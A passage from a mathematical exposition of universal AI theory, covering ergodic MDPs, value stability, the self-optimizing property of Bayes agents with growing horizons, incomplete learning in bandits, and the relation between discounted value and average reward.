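Milder carry-over makes trials unreliable for comparing plans. If the agent always tests one plan before another, wear from the first plan's trials lowers the second plan's returns, and the averages no longer show which plan is better. Carry-over is harmless in the long run if the agent can reverse it. If the technician replaced the frame on request, the amount of wear would be part of the state, and the MDP with this larger state would be ergodic.

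An agent whose class contains only episodic environments assumes that every reset is genuine. AIXI cannot assume this, because for every number $N$ its class contains an environment in which the first $N$ resets are genuine and the next one is not.

### Episodes of random length

The technician might also come at random times. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023), study episodes whose length $H$ comes from a fixed distribution and does not depend on the agent's actions. The reward of step $h$ counts only if the episode lasts that long, so the expected total reward of an episode is

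$$\mathbb E\!\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right] = \sum_{h=1}^{\infty} P(H\ge h)\,\mathbb E[r_h].$$

The right-hand side is a discounted sum over an endless episode, in which step $h$ has weight $P(H\ge h)$. If every step ends the episode with probability $1-\gamma$, the weights are $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\ldots$, which is geometric discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, episodes last ten steps on average. The sum of the weights is the mean length of an episode, so the mean must be finite. This rules out the hyperbolic weights $1/(1+h)$ but allows $h^{-p}$ for every $p>1$. Conversely, any non-increasing weights that start at 1 and have a finite sum correspond to a distribution of lengths, in which an episode lasts exactly $h$ steps with probability $\gamma_h-\gamma_{h+1}$.

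Mandal and colleagues use this correspondence to design a learning algorithm for MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions. It plans with optimistic value estimates, and only up to the step where the remaining weight becomes small. They bound its regret over $T$ episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors, as follows.

| Weight of step $h$ | Bound on the regret over $T$ episodes |
|---|---|
| $\gamma^{h-1}$ | $\sqrt{SAT}\,/\,(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$ |
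| $h^{-p}$ with $p \ge 2$ | $\sqrt{SA}\;T^{\,p/(2p-1)}$ |

The bounds hold once $T$ is large enough, and for $p$ between 1 and 2 there is an additional factor that grows rapidly as $p$ approaches 1. Both bounds grow more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. For $p=2$, the regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ and the algorithm's planning depth grows like $T^{1/3}$. Mandal and colleagues obtain similar guarantees when the learner has to estimate the distribution of episode lengths from earlier episodes.

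These bounds can hold only if regret is measured against a policy that, like the learner, does not know the episode lengths in advance. The paper's formal definition instead compares the learner with a policy chosen for the actual length of each episode, and the paper states that regret in this sense is never greater than regret under the corresponding discount function. A small example contradicts this claim. Suppose an episode lasts one or two steps with equal probability, and the agent can take 0.6 at the first step and nothing afterwards, or nothing at the first step and 1 at the second. An agent that does not know the length does best to take the 0.6, while a policy that knows it would wait in the long episodes and average 0.8. Every learner therefore loses at least 0.2 per episode on average against that policy, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

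The result also has little bearing on discounting over a whole lifetime. Here the weights return to 1 at the start of each episode, and all $T$ episodes count equally. An agent that discounts its entire future geometrically gives distant episodes almost no weight, so it has much less reason to learn in order to improve its performance in them.

### Three meanings of "ergodic"

The word "ergodic" has several definitions for finite MDPs. Hutter requires only that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. Equivalently, the agent can reach every state from every other state, a property that many textbooks call communicating. The agent may still avoid some states under other policies.

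A much stronger condition is that every policy visits every state infinitely often. Fragile with the technician does not satisfy this condition, because a robot that only walks never visits the broken states.

Other authors use the definition from Markov chains, which are processes without actions. They call an MDP ergodic if some policy that depends only on the current state turns it into a chain in which every state can be reached from every other and no state recurs only at multiples of a fixed period greater than one. Episodes of fixed length fail this test because the robot can be at the start only at steps 1, 11, 21 and so on, but this periodicity is harmless for average reward.

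An agent can also recover from its mistakes under a weaker condition than Hutter's, which is that the MDP is weakly communicating. This means that its states fall into two groups. Within the first group, the agent can get from any state to any other. The second group may be empty, and the agent eventually leaves its states for good under every policy. For example, a robot might go through a start-up phase once and then work in an ergodic MDP. It never returns to the start-up states, so the whole MDP is not ergodic in Hutter's sense, but nothing it does during start-up affects the long-run average reward it can achieve.

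| MDP | Every policy keeps visiting every state | Some policy does | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The levers in Fair or Generous, as a single state | yes | yes | yes |
| Fragile with the technician | no | yes | yes |
| The same with a start-up phase | no | no | yes |
| Fragile without the technician | no | no | no |
| Heaven and hell | no | no | no |

The levers satisfy even the strongest condition, but a short-sighted Bayes agent pulls the left one forever. Ergodicity guarantees that the agent can always go back and try something else. Whether it does depends on its discount function, which is why the proof for ergodic MDPs also needs a growing horizon.

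### Where familiar problems belong

In a bandit problem, the next percept depends only on the current action, as with the levers. A single state is enough to describe the problem, so every bandit is ergodic, and a bad action reduces reward only on the step when the agent takes it.

Bandits can still be hard. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers $N$ environments in which one action out of $N$ is correct and all others give no reward. Whatever order an agent tries the actions in, there is an environment in which its first $N-1$ actions are all wrong. If the correct action is a 20-bit code, the agent can fail 1,048,575 times, so an agent that lives for only a million steps may never receive a reward. The class still admits self-optimizing policies, because the average loss goes to zero as the lifetime grows.

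Repeated games of fixed length are episodic if the opponent's moves depend only on the current game. Such a repeated game is an ergodic MDP in Hutter's sense. It can also be treated as a bandit in which each step is a whole game and each action is a plan for that game. The actions must be plans rather than fixed sequences of moves so that the agent can respond to the opponent. If the opponent remembers earlier games, the series is no longer episodic. An opponent that cooperates until the agent first betrays it, and never again afterwards, creates a trap.

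In a classification problem, the agent sometimes sees an object and has to name its class, and at other times sees objects with their correct classes. Its guesses affect its rewards but not which objects it sees next. If the objects are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the agent encounters every possible observation again and again under any policy, so classification is ergodic in all the senses above. The agent doesn't have to explore, because the labelled examples arrive whatever it does.

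Sequence prediction goes beyond finite MDPs, because the next symbol may depend on all the earlier ones. A wrong prediction still does no lasting harm, since the agent cannot influence the sequence. But the size of the class matters. If the class is a countable list of deterministic sequences, the agent can always predict with the first one that fits everything it has seen so far. If the true sequence is number 1,000, the agent makes at most 999 mistakes. The class of all deterministic sequences, however, is uncountable, and for every deterministic policy it contains a sequence that the policy gets wrong at every step.

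The list policy learns equally well from any history because the symbols do not depend on earlier predictions. It therefore meets the premise of the discounted self-optimizing theorem under every discount function, so the Bayes agent for a countable class of such sequences is self-optimizing even if it is short-sighted. This result applies to a class that contains only sequence prediction problems, whereas AIXI, facing the same sequence, also has to consider environments in which its predictions affect what happens later.

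Environments in which the next percept depends only on the last $n$ steps lie between MDPs and environments with unlimited memory. Treating these $n$ steps as the state gives an ordinary MDP with many more states. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) uses this to prove that the Bayes agent is self-optimizing for any countable class of ergodic environments of this kind. The paper takes the theorem as support for the claim that its program, a computable approximation of AIXI, is self-optimizing too. The support is indirect, because the theorem is about an agent that maximises exactly and has a different policy for each lifetime, while the program estimates values by sampling.

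### Value-stable environments

An agent can repair a mistake by getting back to an equally good level of reward, even if it never returns to an earlier state. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, turn this idea into conditions that do not involve states. They call a single policy "self-optimizing", in a third sense of the term, if its average reward over an endless lifetime converges with probability one to the best long-run average $V^*_\nu$ of the true environment.

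An environment is recoverable if, after every possible history, some policy still achieves the best long-run average reward. A related condition for discounted value has the same name. For any countable class of recoverable environments, there is a policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best value infinitely often. The average may fall far below that value in between, because recovery can take longer and longer as time goes on.

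Value stability, which first appeared in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, also limits the cost of recovery. Imagine two agents in the same environment $\nu$. One has acted optimally from the start and can expect the rewards $r^\nu_1,r^\nu_2,\ldots$, whose average converges to $V^*_\nu$. The other has acted arbitrarily until step $k$, when someone tells it what the environment is. The environment is value-stable if, for every history up to step $k$, the second agent has a policy $p$ with

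$$P\!\left(\sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r^\nu_i - \sum_{i=k}^{k+n} r^p_i > d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon \;\middle|\; h_{<k}\right)\le\varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

For each $\varepsilon>0$, the permitted loss $d(k,\varepsilon)$ must grow more slowly than $k$, and the sum of $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ over all $n$ must be finite. The late starter may thus lose some reward while it catches up, but this loss must be a vanishing fraction of the time already spent. Exceptions become increasingly unlikely, at a rate given by $\varphi$ that does not depend on the history.

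Every finite ergodic MDP is value-stable, because the expected time to reach a good state is bounded. Ryabko and Hutter also construct examples with infinitely many states. In one, the agent stands in front of an endless row of levers, numbered from 0, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability. The agent can pull the lever in front of it, move up to the next one, or move down. Moving gives no reward.

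If one move down always takes the agent back to lever 0, this environment is value-stable. There may be no best lever, since the probabilities may keep rising along the row, but an optimal agent can advance slowly enough to be no further than lever $\sqrt k$ at step $k$. An agent that adopts this strategy late can therefore catch up with one move down and at most about $\sqrt k$ moves up. At step 10,000 this takes roughly 100 steps, however far along the row the agent has gone.

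If a move down takes the agent back by only one lever, the environment may not be value-stable. Suppose lever 0 always gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. After 10,000 moves up, the agent needs 10,000 moves to return, during which an optimal agent would collect a reward of 10,000. The loss grows in proportion to $k$, so no suitable $d$ exists. The environment is still recoverable, because the agent can always return to lever 0.

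### Why recovery has to be fast

Slow recovery causes a problem when the agent has to keep testing for something better. Ryabko and Hutter show this with a class of environments in which action $a$ always gives a reward of 1. In environment $\nu_0$, action $b$ always gives a reward of 0. In environment $\nu_s$, for $s = 1,2,\ldots$, action $b$ gives a reward of 2 once the agent has taken $a$ at least $s$ times and has taken $b$ more times in a row than it has taken $a$ altogether. Otherwise $b$ gives a reward of 0.

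An agent in any $\nu_s$ can always repair its mistakes by taking $b$ until the higher reward starts. But an agent that has taken $a$ 1,000 times needs 1,001 successive $b$'s to find out whether there is a higher reward, and if it is in $\nu_0$ its average reward drops to just under 1/2. A failed test does not rule out a higher reward, since $s$ may be greater than 1,000. To succeed in every $\nu_s$, a policy has to keep repeating the test at ever later times. No policy is self-optimizing for this class, because one that does this in $\nu_0$ has an average reward that falls to 1/2 or below infinitely often, although an average of 1 is possible there.

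Ryabko and Hutter prove that a self-optimizing policy exists for every countable class of value-stable environments. For deterministic environments, their construction works roughly as follows. The agent acts on the first environment on its list that fits its history. From time to time it picks another that also fits and would give a higher average reward, and acts on that one instead. If the expected rewards do not appear, it rejects this environment and returns to the first. The reward lost in recovering is a vanishing fraction of the agent's age, so the agent can delay each test until the loss hardly affects its average reward.

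Value stability is sufficient but not necessary. If $\nu_0$ is removed from the class above, none of the remaining environments is value-stable, but the agent can repeat the test until it succeeds, which it eventually will.

The policy in the proof is not a Bayes agent, and the self-optimizing theorem does not automatically extend the result to one. That theorem compares the agent with the best policy for each finite lifetime, which may have a higher average reward than any policy can sustain forever. For example, an environment might let the agent choose at the start how many steps it will receive a reward of 1 before the reward drops permanently to 0.5. The best long-run average is 0.5, but for any given lifetime some policy averages almost 1.

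Ryabko and Hutter also ask what an agent can achieve when some mistakes are permanent. They define the worst-case value of an environment as the highest average reward that the agent can still secure after the most damaging history. Under a condition similar to value stability, a single policy achieves at least this value in every environment of a countable class. In heaven and hell the worst-case value is 0, so the guarantee is trivial. For the robot without a technician, meeting the guarantee can do harm. The worst-case value is 1 in Sturdy, where jumping is always rewarded, and 0 in Fragile, where the robot may already be broken. A policy that meets the guarantee in both must eventually jump, which destroys the robot in Fragile. The cautious policy of always walking fails to meet it because it earns only 0.6 in Sturdy.

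## The Bayes agent in ergodic decision processes and the need for a growing horizon

In a finite ergodic MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can act at random for a while without lasting harm. If it does so for long enough, it sees what every action does in every state. Hutter uses this to construct the policies that the self-optimizing theorem requires, and concludes that the Bayes agent for a class of ergodic MDPs is self-optimizing. For discounted value, he also needs the effective horizon to grow without bound.

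### Exploring at random

Let an ergodic MDP have $S$ states and $A$ actions, and let $p$ be its smallest nonzero transition probability. The rival has a lifetime of $m$ steps and chooses its first $k$ actions uniformly at random.

Suppose we want it to observe a particular transition, such as action $a$ leading from state $s$ to state $s'$. Wherever the rival is now, some route leads to $s$ in at most $S-1$ steps. At each step of the route, the rival picks the right action with probability $1/A$, and the environment then makes the right transition with probability at least $p$. The same holds for the final step from $s$ to $s'$. Within any $S$ steps, the rival therefore observes the transition with probability at least $(p/A)^S$. The $k$ random steps contain about $k/S$ such blocks, so the expected number of observations is at least about

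$$\frac{k}{S}\left(\frac{p}{A}\right)^{S}.$$

This number may be small, but it grows in proportion to $k$. The typical error of a frequency estimated from $n$ observations is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the errors in the estimated transition probabilities shrink like $1/\sqrt k$.

Random exploration can be extremely slow. For the robot in Fragile with the technician, $S=19$, $A=2$ and $p=1$, and the formula guarantees only one observation per ten million steps. The true rate is much higher. The rarest events are the two actions of an intact robot at position 10, which it reaches only by walking nine times in a row. Each occurs on average once in 1,024 episodes, or 10,240 steps. With 30-step episodes instead of ten-step ones, each would occur only once in about a billion episodes.

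### From good estimates to a good policy

After the random phase, the rival follows the policy that would be best if its estimates were exact. This works only if small errors in the estimates cause small losses of reward. Hutter left the proof of this as an exercise in his 2005 book, and Legg gave one in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008).

A finite ergodic MDP always has a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, with the highest possible long-run average reward. Together with the MDP, a stationary policy forms a Markov chain with a matrix $T$ of transition probabilities. The entries of

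$$T^* = \lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}T^i$$

are the long-run fractions of time that the agent spends in each state, for each starting state. Multiplying $T^*$ by the expected rewards gives the long-run average reward. Legg shows that the average over the first $m$ steps differs from this limit by at most a constant times $1/m$.

He then shows that a small change in $T$ causes only a small change in $T^*$. If every state of the chain is reachable from every other, each long-run fraction is a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities. An error of at most $\varepsilon$ in these probabilities therefore changes the average reward by at most $c\varepsilon$, for some constant $c$.

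Write $\rho_\mu(\pi)$ for the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ in the true environment and $\rho_{\hat\mu}(\pi)$ for its average reward in the estimated one. Let $\pi^*$ be the best stationary policy for $\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ the best for $\hat\mu$. Then

$$\rho_\mu(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \rho_{\hat\mu}(\hat\pi)-c\varepsilon\ \ge\ \rho_{\hat\mu}(\pi^*)-c\varepsilon\ \ge\ \rho_\mu(\pi^*)-2c\varepsilon.$$

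The middle inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the estimate. Therefore, $\hat\pi$ loses at most $2c\varepsilon$ per step in the long run.

Legg's argument has a gap. He proves the continuity of $T^*$ only for chains in which every state is reachable from every other, but applies it to all stationary policies, including those that keep the agent in one part of the MDP. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or move between two rooms, with a reward of 0 per step in the first and 1 in the second. An agent that starts in the first room and always stays earns nothing. But if the estimate wrongly includes a 0.001 probability that staying in the first room leads to the second, always staying has a long-run average reward of 1 under the estimate. No policy has a higher average, so the agent might choose to always stay.

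The rival's estimates cannot contain this error. As Hutter notes, a transition with probability zero never occurs, so its observed frequency is exactly zero. Once the rival has seen every possible transition, its estimate gives positive probability to exactly the transitions that are possible in the true environment. Under this condition, the long-run average is continuous for every stationary policy, and the inequalities above hold.

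### Where the rate comes from

The rival can lose reward in two main ways. During the random phase it may lose up to 1 per step, which costs at most $k/m$ when averaged over the whole lifetime. Afterwards it loses at most a constant times $1/\sqrt k$ per step because of errors in its estimates. (Starting the second phase in a bad state adds only a constant to the total loss, because the agent can leave that state. Knowing when its lifetime will end also gains the optimal policy at most a constant.) The average loss is therefore at most about

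$$\frac km+\frac{c}{\sqrt k},$$

where $c$ now stands for a different constant that depends on the environment. A longer random phase increases the first term and reduces the second. With $k=m^{2/3}$, both are proportional to $m^{-1/3}$. The table compares this choice with two others for $c=1$.

| Random steps $k$ | Bound for a lifetime of $10^6$ | Bound for a lifetime of $10^9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $m^{1/2}$ | 0.001 + 0.032 = 0.033 | 0.00003 + 0.0056 = 0.0057 |
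| $m^{2/3}$ | 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020 | 0.0010 + 0.0010 = 0.0020 |
| $m^{3/4}$ | 0.032 + 0.006 = 0.037 | 0.0056 + 0.0004 = 0.0060 |

The bound shrinks only like $m^{-1/4}$ if the agent takes $m^{1/2}$ random steps, which are too few for good estimates, or $m^{3/4}$, which take up too much of its time.

Hutter did not try to find the fastest rate. Better learning algorithms can collect reward while exploring where their estimates are uncertain. Leike cites Auer and colleagues (2009), who bound the regret of one such algorithm by $dS\sqrt{Am}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The diameter $d$ of the MDP is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another. With this algorithm as the comparison policy, the self-optimizing theorem implies that the Bayes agent's average loss in a finite class shrinks like $m^{-1/2}$, again up to logarithmic factors.

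### The discounted case

For discounted value, the rivals must do well from the history the Bayes agent has produced, however little information it contains. Hutter solves this by having the rivals ignore that history. The rival that takes over at step $t$ acts at random for the next $\Delta_t$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from these steps alone, and then follows the best policy for the estimate.

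Since the environment is an MDP, this rival's value depends on the history only through the current state. There are finitely many states, so if the gap between the rival's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero from each state, it also shrinks to zero on every history, including the Bayes agent's.

The length $\Delta_t$ must grow without bound so that the estimates become exact in the limit, but slowly enough that the random steps carry a vanishing share of the remaining discount weight. This is possible if $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ tends to 1, because the share of any fixed number of steps then goes to zero. The rivals can start with a random phase of one step, switch to two steps once the next two always carry less than 1/2 of the remaining weight, to three once the next three always carry less than 1/3, and so on.

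With weights $t^{-2}$, the next $\Delta$ steps carry about $\Delta/(t+\Delta)$ of the remaining weight, so $\Delta_t=\sqrt t$ is a suitable choice. At step 10,000, the random phase then lasts 100 steps and carries about 1% of the remaining weight. At step 1,000,000, it lasts 1,000 steps and carries about 0.1%. Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.99, 100 random steps carry 63% of the remaining weight, no matter how late they begin.

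We must still show that the rival does well after its random phase. We divide the later steps into blocks of $N$ steps. If $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ tends to 1, all the weights within a late block are nearly equal, so the discounted value is approximately a weighted average of the blocks' average rewards. Within a block, no policy's expected average reward exceeds the best long-run average by more than a constant times $1/N$. A stationary policy that is best for the estimate falls short of this long-run average by at most a constant times $1/N$, plus a term for the estimation error. Choosing a large $N$ and then a sufficiently late $t$ makes the gap as small as we like.

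### The corollary and its rate

Combining these rivals with the self-optimizing theorem gives Hutter's corollary. Let $\mathcal M$ be a finite or countable class of ergodic MDPs, with positive prior weight on each. Then, for every true environment $\mu$ in $\mathcal M$:

1. The average loss per step of the Bayes agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps goes to zero as $m$ grows.
2. If $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t\to1$, the discounted value of the Bayes agent converges to the optimal value with probability one, on its own history and on any other policy's.

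For finite classes, Hutter adds that the average loss in the first statement shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-1/3}$. He gives no such rate for infinite classes or for discounted value.

The restriction to finite classes is due to the constants. In environment $\nu$, the rival's average loss is at most $c_\nu m^{-1/3}$, and the bound on the Bayes agent's loss is

$$\frac{m^{-1/3}}{w(\mu)}\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu)\,c_\nu.$$

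The sum is finite for a finite class but may diverge for an infinite one, because random exploration can make $c_\nu$ grow exponentially with the number of states. Simplicity weights do not prevent this, since a short program can describe an MDP with an enormous number of states. If the sum diverges, the loss still goes to zero, but this argument gives no convergence rate.

The restriction to countable classes is less serious. There are uncountably many ergodic MDPs, but those with rational transition probabilities form a countable class that contains arbitrarily close approximations to all the others. Hutter adds that the corollary extends to continuous families of ergodic MDPs under mild conditions.

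He describes the agent with a growing horizon as the first purely Bayesian policy that is self-optimizing for ergodic MDPs and follows a single consistent plan. Earlier methods either used a hand-designed exploration scheme, like the competing methods above, or were Bayesian with a fixed lifetime or geometric discounting. The Bayes agent's policy is usually not stationary, because a mixture of MDPs is not an MDP. The agent may act differently in the same state depending on what it has learned.

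### An ergodic environment is not enough

The corollary requires every environment in the agent's class to be an ergodic MDP, not just the true one, so it does not imply that AIXI succeeds whenever its environment is ergodic.

The competing random policies fail if the class also contains an environment in which an action eliminates all future reward. An agent that avoids this action may never rule that environment out. AIXI's class contains such an environment for every action and every time step, and AIXI can fail even in a bandit problem.

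Legg's notation distinguishes AIXI, which is a single agent, from the agent in his version of the theorem, which has a different prior for each environment class. He shows that there is a suitable Bayes agent for bandits, another for classification problems, another for ergodic MDPs in general, and so on. His conclusion that "universal agents" perform well in a wide range of environments could more easily be misread to mean that one agent does well in all of them.

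### A bandit that defeats a bounded horizon

The second part of the corollary can fail if the horizon stays bounded, even in a class of two bandits. In both bandits, the first arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The second arm always gives a reward of 1 in one bandit, which has prior probability 0.05, and always gives 0 in the other. A single pull of the second arm reveals which bandit the agent is in. Both environments are ergodic, as all bandits are.

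Let $s=\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ be the share of the remaining weight that falls on the next reward. If the agent tries the uncertain arm now and then keeps to the better one, it receives 1 at every step with probability 0.05. With probability 0.95 it receives 0 once and 0.6 from then on. The expected value is

$$0.05+0.95\times0.6\,(1-s)=0.62-0.57s.$$

Never trying is worth 0.6, so trying immediately is better if $s$ is below $0.02/0.57$, or about 3.5%. Equivalently, the remaining weight $\Gamma_t$ must exceed 28.5 times the weight of the next reward.

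Under geometric discounting, $s=1-\gamma$ at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, trying the uncertain arm is worth only 0.563, so the agent pulls the known arm. It learns nothing from this, so it faces the same choice at the next step. Planning to wait $n$ steps before trying has expected value $0.6(1-\gamma^n)+0.563\,\gamma^n$, which is still below 0.6. The agent therefore never tries the uncertain arm, and if that arm gives reward 1, the agent forgoes 0.4 per step forever. The break-even discount factor is $1-0.02/0.57$, or about 0.965.

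If an agent has a finite lifetime and weights every step equally, the remaining weight is the number of remaining steps times the weight of one step. An agent with a lifetime of 28 steps therefore never tries the uncertain arm, while one with a lifetime of 29 steps or more tries it at once.

With the weights $t^{-2}$, the ratio $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t$ is about $t+\tfrac12+\tfrac1{6t}$. This is 27.51 at step 27 and 28.506 at step 28, so trying at once beats never trying from step 28 onwards. But the agent can do better by waiting longer. A plan to try at step $j$ has an expected discounted gain over never trying of

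$$G(j)=0.05\times0.4\,\Gamma_j-0.95\times0.6\,\gamma_j = 0.02\,\Gamma_j-0.57\,\gamma_j.$$

Postponing the test from step $j$ to step $j+1$ changes this gain by

$$G(j+1)-G(j)=0.57\,(\gamma_j-\gamma_{j+1})-0.02\,\gamma_j.$$

As with Poor and Rich, postponing reduces the loss from a failed test but risks missing a step of the higher reward. Postponing is better as long as $\gamma_{j+1}/\gamma_j$ is below $1-0.02/0.57$, which equals the break-even factor. For $t^{-2}$ the ratio is $(j/(j+1))^2$, which stays below this number up to $j=55$, so the best time to test is step 56. Because the discount function is time consistent, the agent carries out this plan.

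A more patient geometric agent, with a factor of 0.97, would try the uncertain arm at step 1, so a bounded horizon does not fail under every prior. But for any geometric factor below 1, the agent gives up under some prior. The table shows results for several prior probabilities that the uncertain arm gives a reward of 1.

| Prior probability | Break-even geometric factor | With $t^{-2}$: trying beats never trying from | With $t^{-2}$: the agent tries at |
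|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.833 | step 6 | step 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.965 | step 28 | step 56 |
| 0.01 | 0.993 | step 148 | step 296 |
| 0.001 | 0.9993 | step 1,498 | step 2,996 |

A lower prior probability delays the agent with a growing horizon, possibly for a very long time, but the corollary guarantees that no positive prior stops it.

Under geometric discounting, no policy is self-optimizing for these two bandits, so the failure is not specific to the Bayes agent. The reason is the same as with the levers that pay 0.7 and either 0.5 or 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, after any history of known-arm pulls, testing the uncertain arm immediately yields a value 0.06 below the optimum if that arm pays 0, while never testing it yields a value 0.4 below the optimum if it pays 1.

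### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists and statisticians studied this effect in bandits long before Hutter. They call it incomplete learning, because an agent that makes the best use of its information may still never find out which arm is better. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild proved that this can happen in bandits with two arms that each pay either 0 or 1 at random. He applied this to a shop that does not know which of two prices is more profitable. Trying the price that seems worse costs profit now, so the shop may settle permanently on the less profitable price.

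John Gittins found a simple description of the best policy for such problems. Each arm has a number, now called its Gittins index, that depends only on what the agent knows about that arm. The index is the fixed reward per step that a known arm would have to give for the agent to be indifferent between it and the uncertain arm. As *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) notes, always pulling an arm with the highest index maximises the expected reward under geometric discounting with an infinite horizon.

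For the uncertain arm above, the index $\lambda$ satisfies $0.05+0.95\,\gamma\lambda=\lambda$, so

$$\lambda=\frac{0.05}{1-0.95\,\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ the uncertain arm's index is 0.345, almost seven times its expected reward of 0.05. The difference is the value of the information that a pull provides. The known arm has a higher index, 0.6, so the agent pulls that arm instead. With $\gamma=0.99$ the uncertain arm's index is 0.84 and the agent tries it.

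*Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (Yu, 2011) proves for a broad family of bandits that if two arms have the same expected immediate reward, the one the Bayes agent knows less about is more desirable. Under geometric discounting, however, this preference for uncertain arms has a limit.

When rewards are random, even an agent that starts by exploring can give up too early. Suppose the known arm pays 0.6 and the other pays 1 with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, each equally likely at first. Let $q$ be the current posterior probability that it is 0.8. If one more pull would reveal the truth completely, trying the arm would be worth

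$$(1-\gamma)(0.2+0.6q)+\gamma(0.6+0.2q).$$

A real pull reveals less and is worth at most this much. With $\gamma=0.9$, the expression is below 0.6 if $q$ is below 1/6. Two failures at the start reduce $q$ from 1/2 to 1/17, after which the agent pulls only the known arm. If the uncertain arm is better, two initial failures have probability $0.2^2$, so the agent abandons the better arm forever with probability at least 4%. A larger $\gamma$ makes this error rarer but does not eliminate it. With $\gamma=0.99$, three failures at the start are enough, which has probability 0.8%. With $\gamma=0.999$, it takes five, which has probability about 0.03%.

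The agent never corrects this error because its situation never changes. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) makes this argument for any decision rule that depends only on the agent's current beliefs. Once such a rule selects an arm with a fixed, known reward, the beliefs stay the same, so it selects that arm at every later step. An agent with the weights $t^{-2}$ corrects the error because its decisions also depend on its age. Its beliefs at step 56 are the same as at step 1, but the next reward now has less weight relative to all later rewards.

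More generally, Yu notes that a known arm, once optimal, stays optimal under "regular" discount functions. A discount function is regular if the fraction of the remaining weight left after one more step, $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$, never increases. This fraction is constant under geometric discounting and falls with a finite lifetime. According to *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015), geometric weights that stop after a finite number of steps are also regular. With the weights $t^{-2}$, the fraction rises towards 1, so the function is not regular and the agent can return to an arm it has neglected.

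*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) warns against blaming incomplete learning on the Gittins index. It notes that the later generalisations of Rothschild's result by Banks and Sundaram (1992) and by Brezzi and Lai (2000) all concern discounted rewards. Kelly proved in 1981 that, without discounting, the corresponding index rule leads to complete learning. Hutter's corollary shows that the Bayes agent can also reach optimal value with discounting, as long as its horizon keeps growing. To the best of his knowledge, this result was new even for bandits.

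## Discounted value, average reward and regret

Suppose an agent starts at the near end of a corridor with eleven positions. It receives a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays there and 1 for each step it stays at the far end. It can move one position per step, but it receives no reward while moving or waiting between the ends. The agent can reach every position from every other, so the corridor is an ergodic MDP.

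The agent knows all this and discounts geometrically with a factor $\gamma$. If it walks to the far end, it receives nothing for ten steps and 1 per step from then on, which is worth $\gamma^{10}$. Staying is worth 0.5, so walking is better only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.933. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking is worth 0.35, so the agent stays. It faces the same choice at every later step, so it stays forever.

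This agent has nothing to learn, and its discounted value is optimal at every step. It is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, but it earns only half the reward it could.

An agent with the weights $t^{-2}$ does better. Postponing its departure from step $j$ to step $j+1$ gains $0.5\,\gamma_j$ and loses $\gamma_{j+10}$, so the agent postpones while $\gamma_{j+10}/\gamma_j$ is below 0.5. This holds up to $j = 24$, so it leaves at step 25. Each of the 24 postponements reduces its total reward by 0.5, so it loses 12 compared with leaving at once, however long it lives.

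### Two limits for the same rewards

For a sequence of rewards $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ between 0 and 1, let

$$U_m = \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m r_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_t = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^\infty \gamma_k r_k$$

be the average reward up to step $m$ and the discounted value from step $t$. Hutter proved in 2006 that if $U_m$ and $V_t$ both converge, they have the same limit. The discount weights must be positive and must never increase, but the theorem requires nothing of the environment. Hutter states it for deterministic rewards. It also covers a policy's expected rewards in a random environment, because these are numbers between 0 and 1 too.

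The corridor is consistent with the theorem, since both limits are 0.5 for the policy that stays and 1 for the policy that walks. The agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ stays because it compares the two policies by their values at the current step, before it has made the walk.

One of the limits may exist without the other. Whether this can happen depends on how fast the ratio $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t$ grows. Hutter calls this ratio the quasi-horizon. It is the number of steps for which the remaining weight would last if every step used up as much as the current one. His conditions are:

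- If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to $t$, convergence of the average reward implies convergence of the discounted value.
- If it grows at most in proportion to $t$, convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average reward.

| Weight of step $t$ | Quasi-horizon | Average implies discounted | Discounted implies average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma^t$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | no | yes |
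| $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | about $2\sqrt t$ | no | yes |
| $t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$ | about $t/(\beta-1)$ | yes | yes |
| $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ | about $t\ln t$ | yes | no |

Each limit guarantees the other only under power discounting. Hutter also shows that neither condition can be weakened. For every non-increasing discount function that violates one of them, he constructs rewards for which the corresponding implication fails.

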